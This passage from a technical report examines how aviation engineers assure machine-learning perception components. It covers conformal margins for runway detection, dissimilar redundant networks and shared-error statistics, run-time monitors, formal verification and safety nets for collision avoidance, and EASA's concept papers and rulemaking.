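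Engineers can also use the Beta distribution to plan how much data to collect, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does for predicting which states a system can reach. For 95% confidence in 99% coverage, they need at least 299 calibration cases, and with exactly 299 the margin is the largest of the errors. Showing an error rate below 1% with the same confidence also takes 299 failure-free tests, so conformal prediction needs as much data as an ordinary test when the guarantee has to hold for the actual calibration set.

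### Fog inside the average

The coverage is also an average over operating conditions, so the miss rate can be much higher in some conditions than overall. Suppose visibility is below 5 km on 3% of approaches, as in the runway finder's operational design domain. An overall miss rate of 1% would allow the margin to miss on a third of those approaches if it never missed on the others. If thick fog occurs on 1% of approaches, the margin could miss on every one of them.

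Engineers can calibrate separately for each condition, which the literature calls group-balanced conformal prediction. Each group then has its own margin and guarantee but also needs its own calibration data. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% in fog requires at least 99 foggy approaches, or 299 for 95% confidence. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues developed their method partly for this situation, because a large dataset may contain very few cases from a particular region. Their example is predicting stress-related failures in different parts of an airframe.

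Dividing inputs into ever smaller groups cannot produce a guarantee for every individual image. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) cites proofs from 2012 that no finite calibration set can provide one without assumptions about the data. The paper instead offers limits on the coverage for individual inputs that hold with a chosen probability. Averaging also gives a weak limit of this kind. If the overall miss rate is 1%, inputs with a miss rate of 10% or more can make up at most a tenth of operation, but that tenth could include all the approaches in fog.

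Separate calibration also requires the system to know which group an approach belongs to. Like separate testing, it cannot cover a condition that nobody has listed.

### Trials on runway images

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the first stage of a landing system similar to Daedalean's. In this stage, a network draws a box around the runway and the system crops the image to that box. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the next stage may not find the runway's corners, so the team wanted boxes that contain the whole runway.

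The team trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, on 11,546 simulated images from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches. The test set had 2,315 images, some real and some simulated. The score for each side of the bounding box was how far the true edge lay outside the predicted one, measured either in pixels or as a fraction of the box's size. The team divided the permitted miss rate of 30% equally among the four sides, allowing 7.5% for each.

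| | Original boxes | Boxes with conformal margins |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mean average precision | 96.9% and 98.1% | 92.7% to 96.7% |
| Mean average precision when a box must contain the whole runway | 0.8% and 1.3% | 52.7% to 56.9% |
| Boxes that contain the whole runway (target 70%) | Not published | 73.9% to 77.1% |
| Average margin added to each side | None | 7 to 12 pixels |

The original detectors scored almost perfectly on the usual measure, but their boxes hardly ever contained the whole runway. If each side of a box is as likely to fall just inside the true edge as just outside it, all four sides fall outside only about once in 16 times. The margins corrected this with little loss of overlap, making the boxes 11% to 16% larger in each direction on average. Coverage was above the target mainly because dividing the miss rate among four sides is cautious. If the sides missed independently,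 the expected coverage would be 0.925⁴, or about 73%.

The experiment shows that conformal margins behave as the theory predicts on runway images, but a 30% miss rate is far too high for a landing system. For a four-sided box, a 1% miss rate requires at least 399 independent calibration images, and a rate of 10⁻⁵ requires about 400,000. Zouzou and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the calibration data match the test conditions. Their coverage figures are averages over real and simulated images, so coverage on the real images alone could be lower. The margins also cannot help when the detector does not find the runway, because there is no box to enlarge.

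Other work on landing systems estimates the uncertainty for each image instead of using a fixed margin. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford and Airbus's A³ laboratory, presents a network that estimates the aircraft's position from runway images. The network also gives its uncertainty with sub-pixel precision, which the system can use to detect faults.

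*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) adds a similar estimate to an existing YOLO network without retraining it. The method assumes the error in each runway corner's position is normally distributed, surrounds the corner with an ellipse that should contain the true position 95% of the time, and carries the uncertainty through to the aircraft's calculated position. Its estimates were better calibrated for runways than for the other test images. The paper attributes this to the limited variety of runway shapes and viewing angles.

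Unlike a fixed margin, these estimates can be wider for a blurred corner than for a sharp one. But as with Levy and Perl's method, checking common errors cannot confirm that the assumed distribution holds for very rare ones. Zouzou and colleagues suggest applying conformal prediction to the output of other uncertainty methods, which would correct the average coverage without assuming a normal distribution. The combined margin would widen in fog only as far as the network's uncertainty estimates increased there.

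## Redundancy, monitors and formal proof

Tests can show that a network fails on fewer than one approach in 1,000, but hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions have much stricter targets. Designers who cannot prove more about the network can add a second network and compare their outputs, or add a monitor that switches to a simpler function when something looks wrong. For some small networks, they can replace sampling with a check of every possible input.

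### The sign reader with one network

Dmitriev and colleagues built the first version of their sign reader for level D, where the network's weights need no links to requirements. They wrote requirements in ordinary text, treated the training images as requirements too, and reviewed both by hand. The system had to recognise signs less than 75 metres away, respond within half a second and find signs correctly at least 95% of the time. A detection was correct if the network gave the right class of sign and its box overlapped the true one by more than half.

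The team tested the network on the held-out 30% of simulated images, plus images of darkness, poor visibility and objects other than signs that had writing on them. Early results fell short of the target. They traced most failures to conditions with too few training images and to errors in the labelled positions. After corrections, the network scored above 99% on the simulated and real images combined.

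The team called that score precision, but they divided the correct detections by the number of real signs, which is recall, so false detections in ordinary images did not lower it. There were also only about 50 real images. Even a perfect result on 50 independent images would show only that the network misses fewer than 5.8% of signs, which is not enough to support the 95% requirement.

### Two networks and a comparator

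The version that warns the crew and then brakes needs level C, which brings back objectives that a network cannot meet. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, studied how the system's architecture could compensate. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, applied this with two dissimilar networks and a comparator. They argue that each network then needs only level D, although the whole system reaches level C.

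| | YOLOv2 network | Faster R-CNN network |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Finds and classifies signs in one step | Proposes possible locations, then classifies them |
| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Source of training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |

Different people developed the two networks, and the requirements also call for different processors. The comparator checks that both networks report the same class of sign in roughly the same place. It measures the overlap of their boxes by dividing their shared area by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. If the classes match and the overlap is at least 0.32, the comparator forwards the YOLOv2 network's answer. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid.

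The team chose a threshold of 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. On the simulated test images, the overlap averaged 0.66 and fitted a Beta distribution with parameters 5.88 and 3.01, which puts about 2% of the pairs below 0.32. (The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.54, but the fitted distribution implies 0.15, and a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have one above 0.5.) The threshold is therefore based on how often the comparator may interrupt the service rather than on how large an error it has to catch. Two boxes of equal size still pass if one is shifted sideways by half its width.

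A comparator also does not identify which network is right. If one network detects a "no entry" sign and the other misses it, the crew learns that the output is invalid but gets no warning about the sign. A system that warned whenever either network detected a sign would miss fewer signs but give more false warnings.

The paper analyses 23 software objectives that matter at level C. The team met 14 directly. For four objectives on testing the installed program, it tested the trained model instead. It used the architecture to justify the remaining five, which include traceability of the low-level requirements and statement coverage. The second network therefore substitutes for evidence that engineers cannot obtain about the first. This works only if the two networks rarely make the same mistake, and the paper does not report how often they do.

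The networks have at least one possible common cause of error. Both sets of images come from simulators and follow the same data requirements, which specify three American airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and distances of 10 to 16 metres. If these requirements leave something out, such as damaged signs, both sets of images may lack it. The distances are also short for a system that brakes. An aeroplane taxiing at 30 knots covers 16 metres in about a second, and Pai's calculation for a similar system allowed the pilot three seconds to react.

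### What shared errors cost

Suppose that each of two networks is wrong on one approach in 1,000, and that the system fails only if both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens on one approach in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each network's errors have a cause that affects both. The probability that both fail is

0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

| Share of errors with a common cause | Probability that both networks fail | Improvement over one network |
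|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 500 times |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91 times |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 times |
| 20% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 times |

Once the share of one network's errors that the other also makes exceeds about 1%, the joint failure rate depends almost entirely on that share. To show that the share is below 5%, engineers would need to observe 59 errors by one network, none of them shared by the other, which takes about 59,000 approaches. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 such errors and about three million approaches, as many as they would need to demonstrate a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁶ directly. The second network makes the system safer, but without an assumption about shared errors it does not reduce the testing needed to prove a given rate.

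### Programs that fail together

The best-known experiment on shared errors tested ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) collected 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Programmers at two universities wrote the versions from the same specification without contact with each other. Every version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

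The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes the paper's conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". The same team later attributed most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

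Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. But the improvement was only threefold, and if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once.

By the published figures, the 5,452 groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each. A majority vote can fail only on the 429 inputs where at least two programs failed, so these groups must have failed on nearly the same inputs. A single fault, or a closely related set, in about 18 of the 48 programs would explain this pattern. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous.

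Neither experiment involved networks that interpret images, so neither figure can go into the table above. The underlying reason does carry over, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee analysed this effect for software. If θ is the probability that a separately developed version fails on a particular input, and *p* is the average of θ over all inputs, then

probability that two versions both fail = *p*² + variance of θ

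Suppose the sun is low on 1% of approaches, and each network is wrong on 10% of those and on no others. Each network's overall error rate is then 10⁻³. Even if the networks' errors on low-sun approaches are independent of each other, both are wrong with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times the 10⁻⁶ expected if their errors were independent across all approaches.

Using different sensors avoids some of these shared difficulties, since darkness affects a camera but not a radar. The system still has to combine the results, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe a case where this failed. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, as it switched between sensors and their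 answers changed, and it never worked out her path.

### Monitors and run-time assurance

A monitor checks the network while the aircraft is operating. One type, the out-of-distribution detector, looks for inputs unlike the training data. During development, engineers record some property of the training images, such as the range of outputs each unit produces. In flight, the monitor measures how far each new image departs from that record and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Dmitriev and colleagues suggested using unit output ranges this way, but noted that engineers might have to combine several units and choose the layers carefully.

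Another type of monitor checks the network's output or the aircraft's behaviour. In run-time assurance, the network outputs a command, and a conventionally developed monitor tests whether it would keep the aircraft within fixed limits. If it would, the command goes through; otherwise, a simple backup function takes control. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes this arrangement.

A virtual fence for an unmanned aircraft is a good example, because conventional navigation equipment can measure the aircraft's position and conventional guidance can turn it back. The monitor must act early enough to leave room for the turn. An aircraft flying straight at the fence at 30 metres per second needs about 160 metres to turn away with a 30° bank. If the monitor takes up to a second to react, the backup has to take over at least 190 metres from the fence, and further away in a tailwind. The aircraft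 crosses the fence only if the navigation, monitor or backup fails, however badly the network flies.

This arrangement also supports a stronger calculation than two networks do. If a monitor and backup are simple enough, engineers may be able to argue that they probably contain no faults, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "possibly perfect". Suppose the network proposes a dangerous command on one flight in 1,000, and there is one chance in 1,000 that the monitor or backup contains a fault. The probability of crossing the fence on a flight is then at most about 10⁻⁶. Multiplying is reasonable here because a monitor and backup without faults are right on every input, including the ones that are hard for the network. The evidence that they are free of faults must still be separate from the evidence about the network.

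*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, combines statistical analysis with run-time monitoring for a camera network that guides an unmanned aircraft along a runway. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, assessed run-time assurance among other ways to reduce risk, but found that safe use in critical systems would require significant advances in assurance and certification.

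### The monitor's own miss rate

The fence monitor compares a measured position with a known line. A monitor that looks for unusual images is itself making a statistical judgement, and it will sometimes be wrong. If *m* is the share of the network's errors that the monitor misses,

rate of undetected errors = network's error rate × *m*

If a network is wrong on one approach in 1,000 and its monitor misses 1% of those errors, the rate of undetected errors is 10⁻⁵ per approach. To demonstrate that the monitor's miss rate *m* is below 1%, engineers need to show that it catches all of 299 independent errors. At one error per 1,000 approaches, collecting them takes about 300,000 approaches, as many as it takes to demonstrate the 10⁻⁵ rate by testing the network and monitor together.

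Engineers could collect errors faster by flying in fog or altering images in a simulator. But a monitor that catches errors caused by artificial noise may miss those that occur in service. The value of *m* depends on the mix of errors, just as a network's error rate depends on the mix of approaches.

An out-of-distribution monitor can also miss errors, because a network can be wrong about images that resemble its training data. If 20% of the network's errors occur on such images, the monitor can reduce the error rate by at most a factor of five unless it rejects some of those images too. It may also reject unusual images that the network would have handled correctly.

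False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. Suppose the network errs on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor catches 99% of those errors but also raises an alarm on 1% of the approaches where the network is right. In 10,000 approaches, it would catch about ten errors and raise about 100 false alarms. Crews might come to distrust the monitor, and pilotless aircraft would abandon about 100 good approaches.

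### Checking every input

For some networks, engineers can prove that no input produces a forbidden output. The absolute-value network, which was wrong near 2, illustrates the method. Each of its units replaces negative sums with zero, so its output is made of straight lines that meet at 0 and 1.9. The error along each line is also straight, so it is largest at one of the ends. Engineers therefore need to check only −2, 0, 1.9 and 2. The output is exact at the first three, but the error of 1 at 2 breaks the network's requirement.

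Larger networks have many more pieces. Each unit can be on or off, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, though many never occur. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reviews programs that search these combinations. One of them, Reluplex, proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Other, faster methods calculate a region certain to contain every possible output, but that region may be too broad to show whether a property holds. A comparison of several tools found none that was both complete and able to handle large networks.

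Collision-avoidance networks suit this kind of proof because they have only a few inputs, such as distance and heading, and engineers can state exactly what the output should be. Camera networks have neither advantage. Even with a much faster program, engineers would still have to define mathematically which combinations of pixels show a runway before they could prove a property such as "if the image shows a runway, the reported corners are within three pixels."

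Engineers can state and sometimes prove a weaker property called robustness, which means that small changes to a particular image do not alter the network's answer. A robust network could still consistently place the runway ten metres too far to the left. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that safety requires accurate perception, not just robustness, and that robustness proofs have worked only for relatively simple systems.

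### Safety nets

A safety net combines a neural network with a table that corrects the network's mistakes. ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, looks up its advice in tables that are too large for current avionics computers. A reduced version of the tables needs at least 4 GiB of memory, and one recent flight management computer has 512 MB. Developers can train networks to reproduce the tables in less space, but the networks get some entries wrong.

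Christensen and colleagues trained networks for VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart. They then ran the networks on every point in the original tables and stored the correct advice for each point where a network was wrong. In use, the system first checks the stored corrections and uses the network only if none matches the current situation.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
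| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs to each network | 3 | 4 |
| Table points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

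The combined system agrees with the table at every point, however poor the network is, because a worse network only requires more corrections. The team therefore used all the data for both training and testing. The data include every possible input, so there is no unseen data on which the network could do worse.

The memory saving is less convincing. The team compares its totals with the 4 GiB for ACAS X, a much larger system. For the two smaller systems, a plain table with one byte per point would give the same answers and take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the safety nets. The team expects tighter packing to shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB. The benefit is untested on a full-sized system, which would have up to 1.2 billion points in each part of the table. Checking that many points at 20 microseconds each would take less than seven hours, so the open question is how many corrections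 the system would have to store.

The guarantee applies only at the table points. The horizontal system has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, about 9° apart, and the software rounds each measurement to the nearest one. If the other aircraft is 10,000 feet away, rounding can shift its position sideways by nearly 800 feet. In a smaller 2021 study, which Christensen and colleagues summarise, researchers divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network was right throughout each one. They then stored corrections for the boxes where the proof failed. This approach covers the values between points, but the study fixed both aircraft's speeds and covered only the moment of closest approach.

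Even a complete proof shows only that the system agrees with its table, not that the table gives good advice or that the sensors supply correct positions.

### Confidence from separately assured parts

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that neither testing nor an understanding of the design can give enough confidence in a learned component of a critical system. They propose placing as little trust in the component as possible and relying on simpler, separately assured parts around it. They consider improving the network worthwhile too, but do not regard a well-trained and carefully tested network as assured.

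Their comparison of possible designs shows how much depends on what the guard knows about the surroundings.

| Design | Weakness | Rating for the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception and control with no guard | Nothing catches an error | Unassured |
| Conventional guard that checks commands using the network's view of the surroundings | The view may be wrong | Not assurable |
| Same guard, but two dissimilar perception systems contribute to the view | Both may make the same error | Weakly assurable |
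| Separate conventional backup that does not use learned perception | May act crudely or too often | Assured |

Even with perfect software, the guard in the second row could approve a turn into an aircraft that the network failed to see. The backup in the last row avoids this but is limited to what simple sensors can detect. The equivalent of this backup in cars is automatic emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which existing systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions.

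Nuclear power stations use layers of protection that make a crude backup acceptable. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in when conditions approach the edge of the safe range, and a highly assured shutdown system acts only if both have failed. The first two do not have to meet the full safety target, but they make shutdowns rare enough to tolerate. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same layering for learned systems, with dissimilar networks reducing the demands on a conventional backup. They also propose several backups, each designed for a narrow set of conditions, with an assured detector to choose between them.

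Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the main objection to this approach, which is that perception often has no simple, verified substitute. Engineers use a network to find a runway in an image because they could not write conventional software that does it well enough. An aircraft with a conventional position source accurate enough to check the camera fully could usually steer by that source instead. A less accurate source can still catch large errors. A satellite position that is good to ten metres would show that the network had mistaken a road for the runway, but not that its estimate of the centreline was three metres off.

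How much this matters depends on whether the aircraft has a safe action that does not require seeing the runway. During an approach, it can usually climb away and try again, so if a monitor rejects a doubtful image, the aircraft loses time and burns extra fuel. After touchdown, the aircraft may have no such option, as in the runway-alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied.

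## What European and American rules and standards ask for

A monitor or a second network can reduce the evidence needed for the main network, but the manufacturer must still persuade a regulator that the evidence is enough. As of October 2026, EASA has no general rule in force for learned functions, and the FAA appears to have none either. EASA has published a long list of objectives, which it can apply to individual projects and has begun to turn into rules. The FAA settles its requirements with each applicant. Both expect to draw on ED-324/ARP6983, which is still a draft, though EUROCAE once planned to publish it in 2025.

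### How EASA's guidance becomes binding

EASA sets out its expectations in a series of Concept Papers. Issue 01 (December 2021) covered AI that assists a person, which EASA calls Level 1. Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (March 2024), added Level 2, in which people and an AI system share a task. A runway finder that only displays the runway's outline is Level 1, and one that steers while a pilot supervises is Level 2. These levels describe how people and machines divide the work, while a system's design assurance level depends on what happens when it is wrong.

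A Concept Paper is not a rule, and EASA warns in Issue 02 that the guidance is not definitive and that following it does not guarantee approval. But EASA can make the objectives binding on a particular project through a special condition, a requirement that a regulator adds when existing rules do not adequately cover a new kind of design. The central requirement of EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, is that applicants show they comply with each applicable objective in the main chapter of Issue 01.

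EASA justified the special condition by saying that the rules for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability or ethics. It did not list error rates as a gap, presumably because the existing safety rule already limits how often a failure condition may occur, whatever technology causes it. The probability targets therefore apply to a network as to any other equipment, and learning assurance is part of the evidence that the network meets them.

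In Issue 01, EASA also expected to approve learned components only at level C and below, and did not expect to let applicants lower a network's level through system architecture. Under these limits, EASA would not accept the argument by Dmitriev and colleagues that two level D networks and a comparator can make up a level C system, or approve the hypothetical level A runway-alignment system of Paul and colleagues.

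### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that descends from system requirements to code, then climbs back up through tests of larger and larger parts. A joint report by EASA and Daedalean describes a W-shaped version for machine learning, which grew out of their first study in 2020. The W has two descents because engineers build the network twice, first as a trained model on a development computer and then as a program for the aircraft.

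| Step | What the engineers do |
|---|---|
| Requirements for the learned component | Derive them from the system's requirements, and define the operating conditions and the data needed |
| Data management | Collect, label, prepare and divide the data |
| Learning process management | Choose the type of network, the training method and the measures of success |
| Model training | Train the network and record the result |
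| Learning process verification | Test the trained model |
| Model implementation | Convert the model into a program for the aircraft's computer |
| Inference model verification and integration | Test the converted model and combine it with the surrounding equipment |
| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the data and the training evidence are sound |
| Requirements verification | Show that the whole component meets its requirements |

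Conventional processes still apply to the system around the network, and other software follows its own V-shaped development process in parallel. Engineers also repeat steps. After a poor test result, for example, they may collect more data or change the operating conditions.

### Requirements and operating conditions

The applicant first writes a learning assurance plan, which explains how the team will meet each objective and corresponds to the certification plan for ordinary software. EASA then asks for safety, information security, functional, operational and interface requirements. The operational requirements must state what data the system will record and how it will detect that it has left its operating conditions, that an input is unlike the training data or that performance is falling. The manufacturer must therefore plan in-service monitoring before it trains the network.

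EASA separates the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component, and asks for recorded links between the two. For example, a landing system might work in visibility down to 1 km while its network's ODD includes only visibility of 2 km or more, with other equipment handling the range between. The ODD may also include parameters that matter only to the sensor, such as contrast or the blur caused by vibration. One parameter's range may depend on another's value. The ODD is occasionally wider than the system's domain, because training on more extreme cases can improve the network's performance on ordinary ones.

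Engineers may also narrow the ODD to the area where the network performs as required, and EASA suggests that they could stop adjusting it once the network reaches certain performance targets. Narrowing the ODD is reasonable during development but risky with test data. Suppose a runway finder fails on four of 3,000 test approaches, all with the sun less than 12° from the camera's line of sight. If the team raises the ODD's lower limit for this angle from 10° to 12°, the remaining approaches contain no failures, but only because the team chose the new limit to exclude them. It would need a new sample to find out whether the network also fails at 13°.

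Experts in the system and in machine learning then check whether the ODD's parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete. EASA wants industry standards to guide the choice of parameters, but the main candidate, ED-324, is unfinished. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving limited guidance on how to derive an ODD and a network from assumptions about the system's operation, with traceable links between them.

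The team must pass any derived requirement to the people doing the safety assessment, as under DO-178C. EASA expects each of the data, training and implementation steps to produce such requirements.

### Data management

EASA bases its data quality requirements on ED-76A, a standard for processing aeronautical data. The applicant has to specify the data's accuracy, resolution, format and origin, how people will label it, and how the team will protect it from corruption. The data must also still be valid when the system enters service. Photographs of a runway taken before the airport repainted its markings might fail this requirement.

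The training, validation and test sets must be independent, but EASA suggests that it could accept some overlap between the test set and the other two for less critical components. If 20% of the test approaches also appeared in training and the network gets all of those right, its true error rate on new approaches is 25% higher than the measured one, since 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. With that overlap, a test of 2,995 approaches without an error would support a limit of about one failure in 800 instead of one in 1,000. This may be tolerable for a minor failure condition if the applicant knows how large the overlap is. Images that are similar to the training images have the same effect but are harder to count.

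Data preparation can also remove the cases that matter most. EASA's examples of acceptable methods include filling in missing values with an average and capping or removing outliers (data points far from the rest). In a set of runway images, the outliers might be the only images of approaches in blowing sand. EASA asks applicants to check that the data still meet their quality requirements after every change, which should prevent this loss if the requirements cover blowing sand. Any preparation that the aircraft must repeat in flight, such as cropping the image, becomes a requirement on the installed software.

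To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into a grid and counting the data points in each cell, much as Stefani and colleagues did for VerticalCAS. For data with many dimensions, it suggests reducing each data point to two or three numbers and plotting them. The points should fill the plot evenly, and the applicant should thin out dense clusters or add examples in the gaps. But thinning out a cluster makes the data less representative if most real approaches fall in it.

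EASA acknowledges that assessing completeness takes a lot of expert work and judgement in each case. In Issue 02, it expected the MLEAP project to supply further methods, but the project found no method sufficient on its own. Applicants therefore have an objective to meet and several partial methods, but no agreed threshold for success.

### Training, testing and installation

Before training, the applicant chooses the type of network, how to train it, how to set its starting weights, and what levels of bias and variance are acceptable. Bias is the error that remains on average, for example because the network is too simple for the task. Variance is how much the result changes when engineers train on a different sample of data. Suppose a team trains five networks on different samples and gets error rates of 0.8%, 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.1% and 4.0%. The 4.0% result shows that the training process is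 unreliable, even if the team installs the network that had the 0.8% error rate.

Engineers then evaluate the trained model against its requirements on the test set. They also have to verify that it is stable throughout its operational design domain (ODD), meaning that small changes in the input produce only small changes in the output. Finally, they test its robustness in adverse conditions, such as unusual or disturbed inputs.

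During implementation, the team identifies every conversion that could alter the network's behaviour, such as rounding the weights to fewer digits. Conventional standards apply to the resulting software and hardware. The team then repeats the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted model and assesses any differences between the test computer and the one in the aircraft. The method of Valot and colleagues, which compares the outputs of the trained and installed models, suits this step.

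EASA expects applicants to use the same test set for the trained model and the converted one. This does no harm if engineers only confirm that the conversion worked. But if they try ten ways of rounding the weights and keep the one with the best test score, they are using the test data to select a network, and they need to correct for repeated tests or use a new sample.

The independent data and learning verification comes after these tests. It checks that the team used the right data sets for training and testing, and that the network has the claimed generalisation and robustness. It can catch a test image that leaked into the training set, or a group of failures that somebody relabelled as outliers, but not a condition that is missing from both the ODD and the data.

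### What takes the place of structural coverage

No single objective replaces structural coverage. The work that coverage analysis does for ordinary code is spread across several objectives.

| What coverage analysis does for code | What EASA asks for with a network |
|---|---|
| Shows that the tests missed part of the program | Check of the data sets against the ODD |
| Reveals a missing requirement | Expert review of the ODD, and a search for edge cases and novel inputs during training |
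| Reveals a function that nobody asked for | Tests of stability and robustness |
| Finds untested inference code | Ordinary structural coverage, as the code's level requires |

EASA's change in wording reflects the same shift. Its 2022 special condition described the challenge as guaranteeing that a network has no "unintended function", while Issue 02 refers to the absence of "unintended behaviour". Engineers can look for an unintended function inside a program, but they observe behaviour from outside, by trying inputs.

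How well this works depends on how finely engineers divide the ODD. With one random test per bin, using 40 bins instead of ten would raise the chance of exposing the absolute-value network's error from about 21% to 85%. EASA lets the applicant choose bin sizes to suit each operating parameter, but there is no obvious bin size for camera input.

### Where EASA asks for numbers

The limits on a network's errors come from the safety assessment, and the applicant records them in the component's safety requirements. EASA also asks for numerical limits on bias, variance, stability and robustness, but lets applicants propose the values. Applicants must provide quantifiable generalisation bounds and then verify them on the test data.

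Because generalisation bounds are usually too loose to be useful for a large neural network that processes camera images, an applicant would probably have to rely on a confidence bound from a held-out test and explain that choice in the plan for learning assurance. The objectives set no common confidence level or sample size, so two applicants addressing the same hazard could propose very different amounts of testing.

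*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) cites earlier criticism that engineers can verify some of EASA's objectives only empirically and cannot verify others at all. Showing that a dataset completely covers a camera's operating conditions may be an example of the second kind. An applicant can still make a reasonable case, but EASA's specialists must then judge whether the data are complete enough, without a test that an outsider could repeat.

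### From guidance to rules

In November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that new aviation rules must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft.

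According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems, and was open for comment for three months. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add this generic framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work list regulations on pilot licensing, air traffic control, aerodromes, airspace for drones and information security, along with the certification specifications for aircraft. Until the framework is in those rules, the special condition and similar project documents matter more to a manufacturer than the first proposal.

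The recent work that EASA (2026) described in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities did not include the second proposal. The current phase of EASA's AI programme runs until 2027, according to Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The slides also compare the ethics objectives in the Concept Paper with the AI Act's articles on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. EASA planned, for example, to keep the objective on environmental impact but move overreliance on AI into human factors.

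Much of the NPA's content was already in Issue 02. The NPA would mainly change its legal status, from guidance that EASA could invoke for a project to specifications that apply generally. *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article from Halldale, describes the proposed requirements as independent of any particular technology. If so, they may remain valid as methods change, but standards such as ED-324 will have to define how much evidence is enough.

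Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which EASA (2026) published in June and opened to comments until 12 August, extends the technical scope instead. Issue 02 applied to supervised and unsupervised learning, and only at Levels 1 and 2. The new issue adds three things:

- **Reinforcement learning**, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns from a score for the results.
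- **Symbolic AI**, which reasons from written rules and stored knowledge.
- **Level 3 systems**, in which the human user may be far away or not involved during the operation.

Reinforcement learning does not fit easily into the data steps of the W-shaped process because it has no fixed collection of labelled examples to divide into three sets. The applicant instead has to show that the simulator's situations represent real operation. Symbolic AI fits conventional assurance better because people can read its rules. EASA had already noted in Issue 02 that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards such methods.

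Issue 03, the last Concept Paper planned under EASA's current roadmap, widens the range of systems that an applicant can discuss with EASA. It is still only a proposal and, like the earlier issues, is guidance.

### ED-324/ARP6983

EUROCAE's working group WG-114 and SAE's committee G-34 formed a joint committee in 2019 and have since published a Statement of Concerns and a set of definitions. Their main task is to write ED-324/ARP6983, a development and assurance standard that they want European and American regulators to accept.

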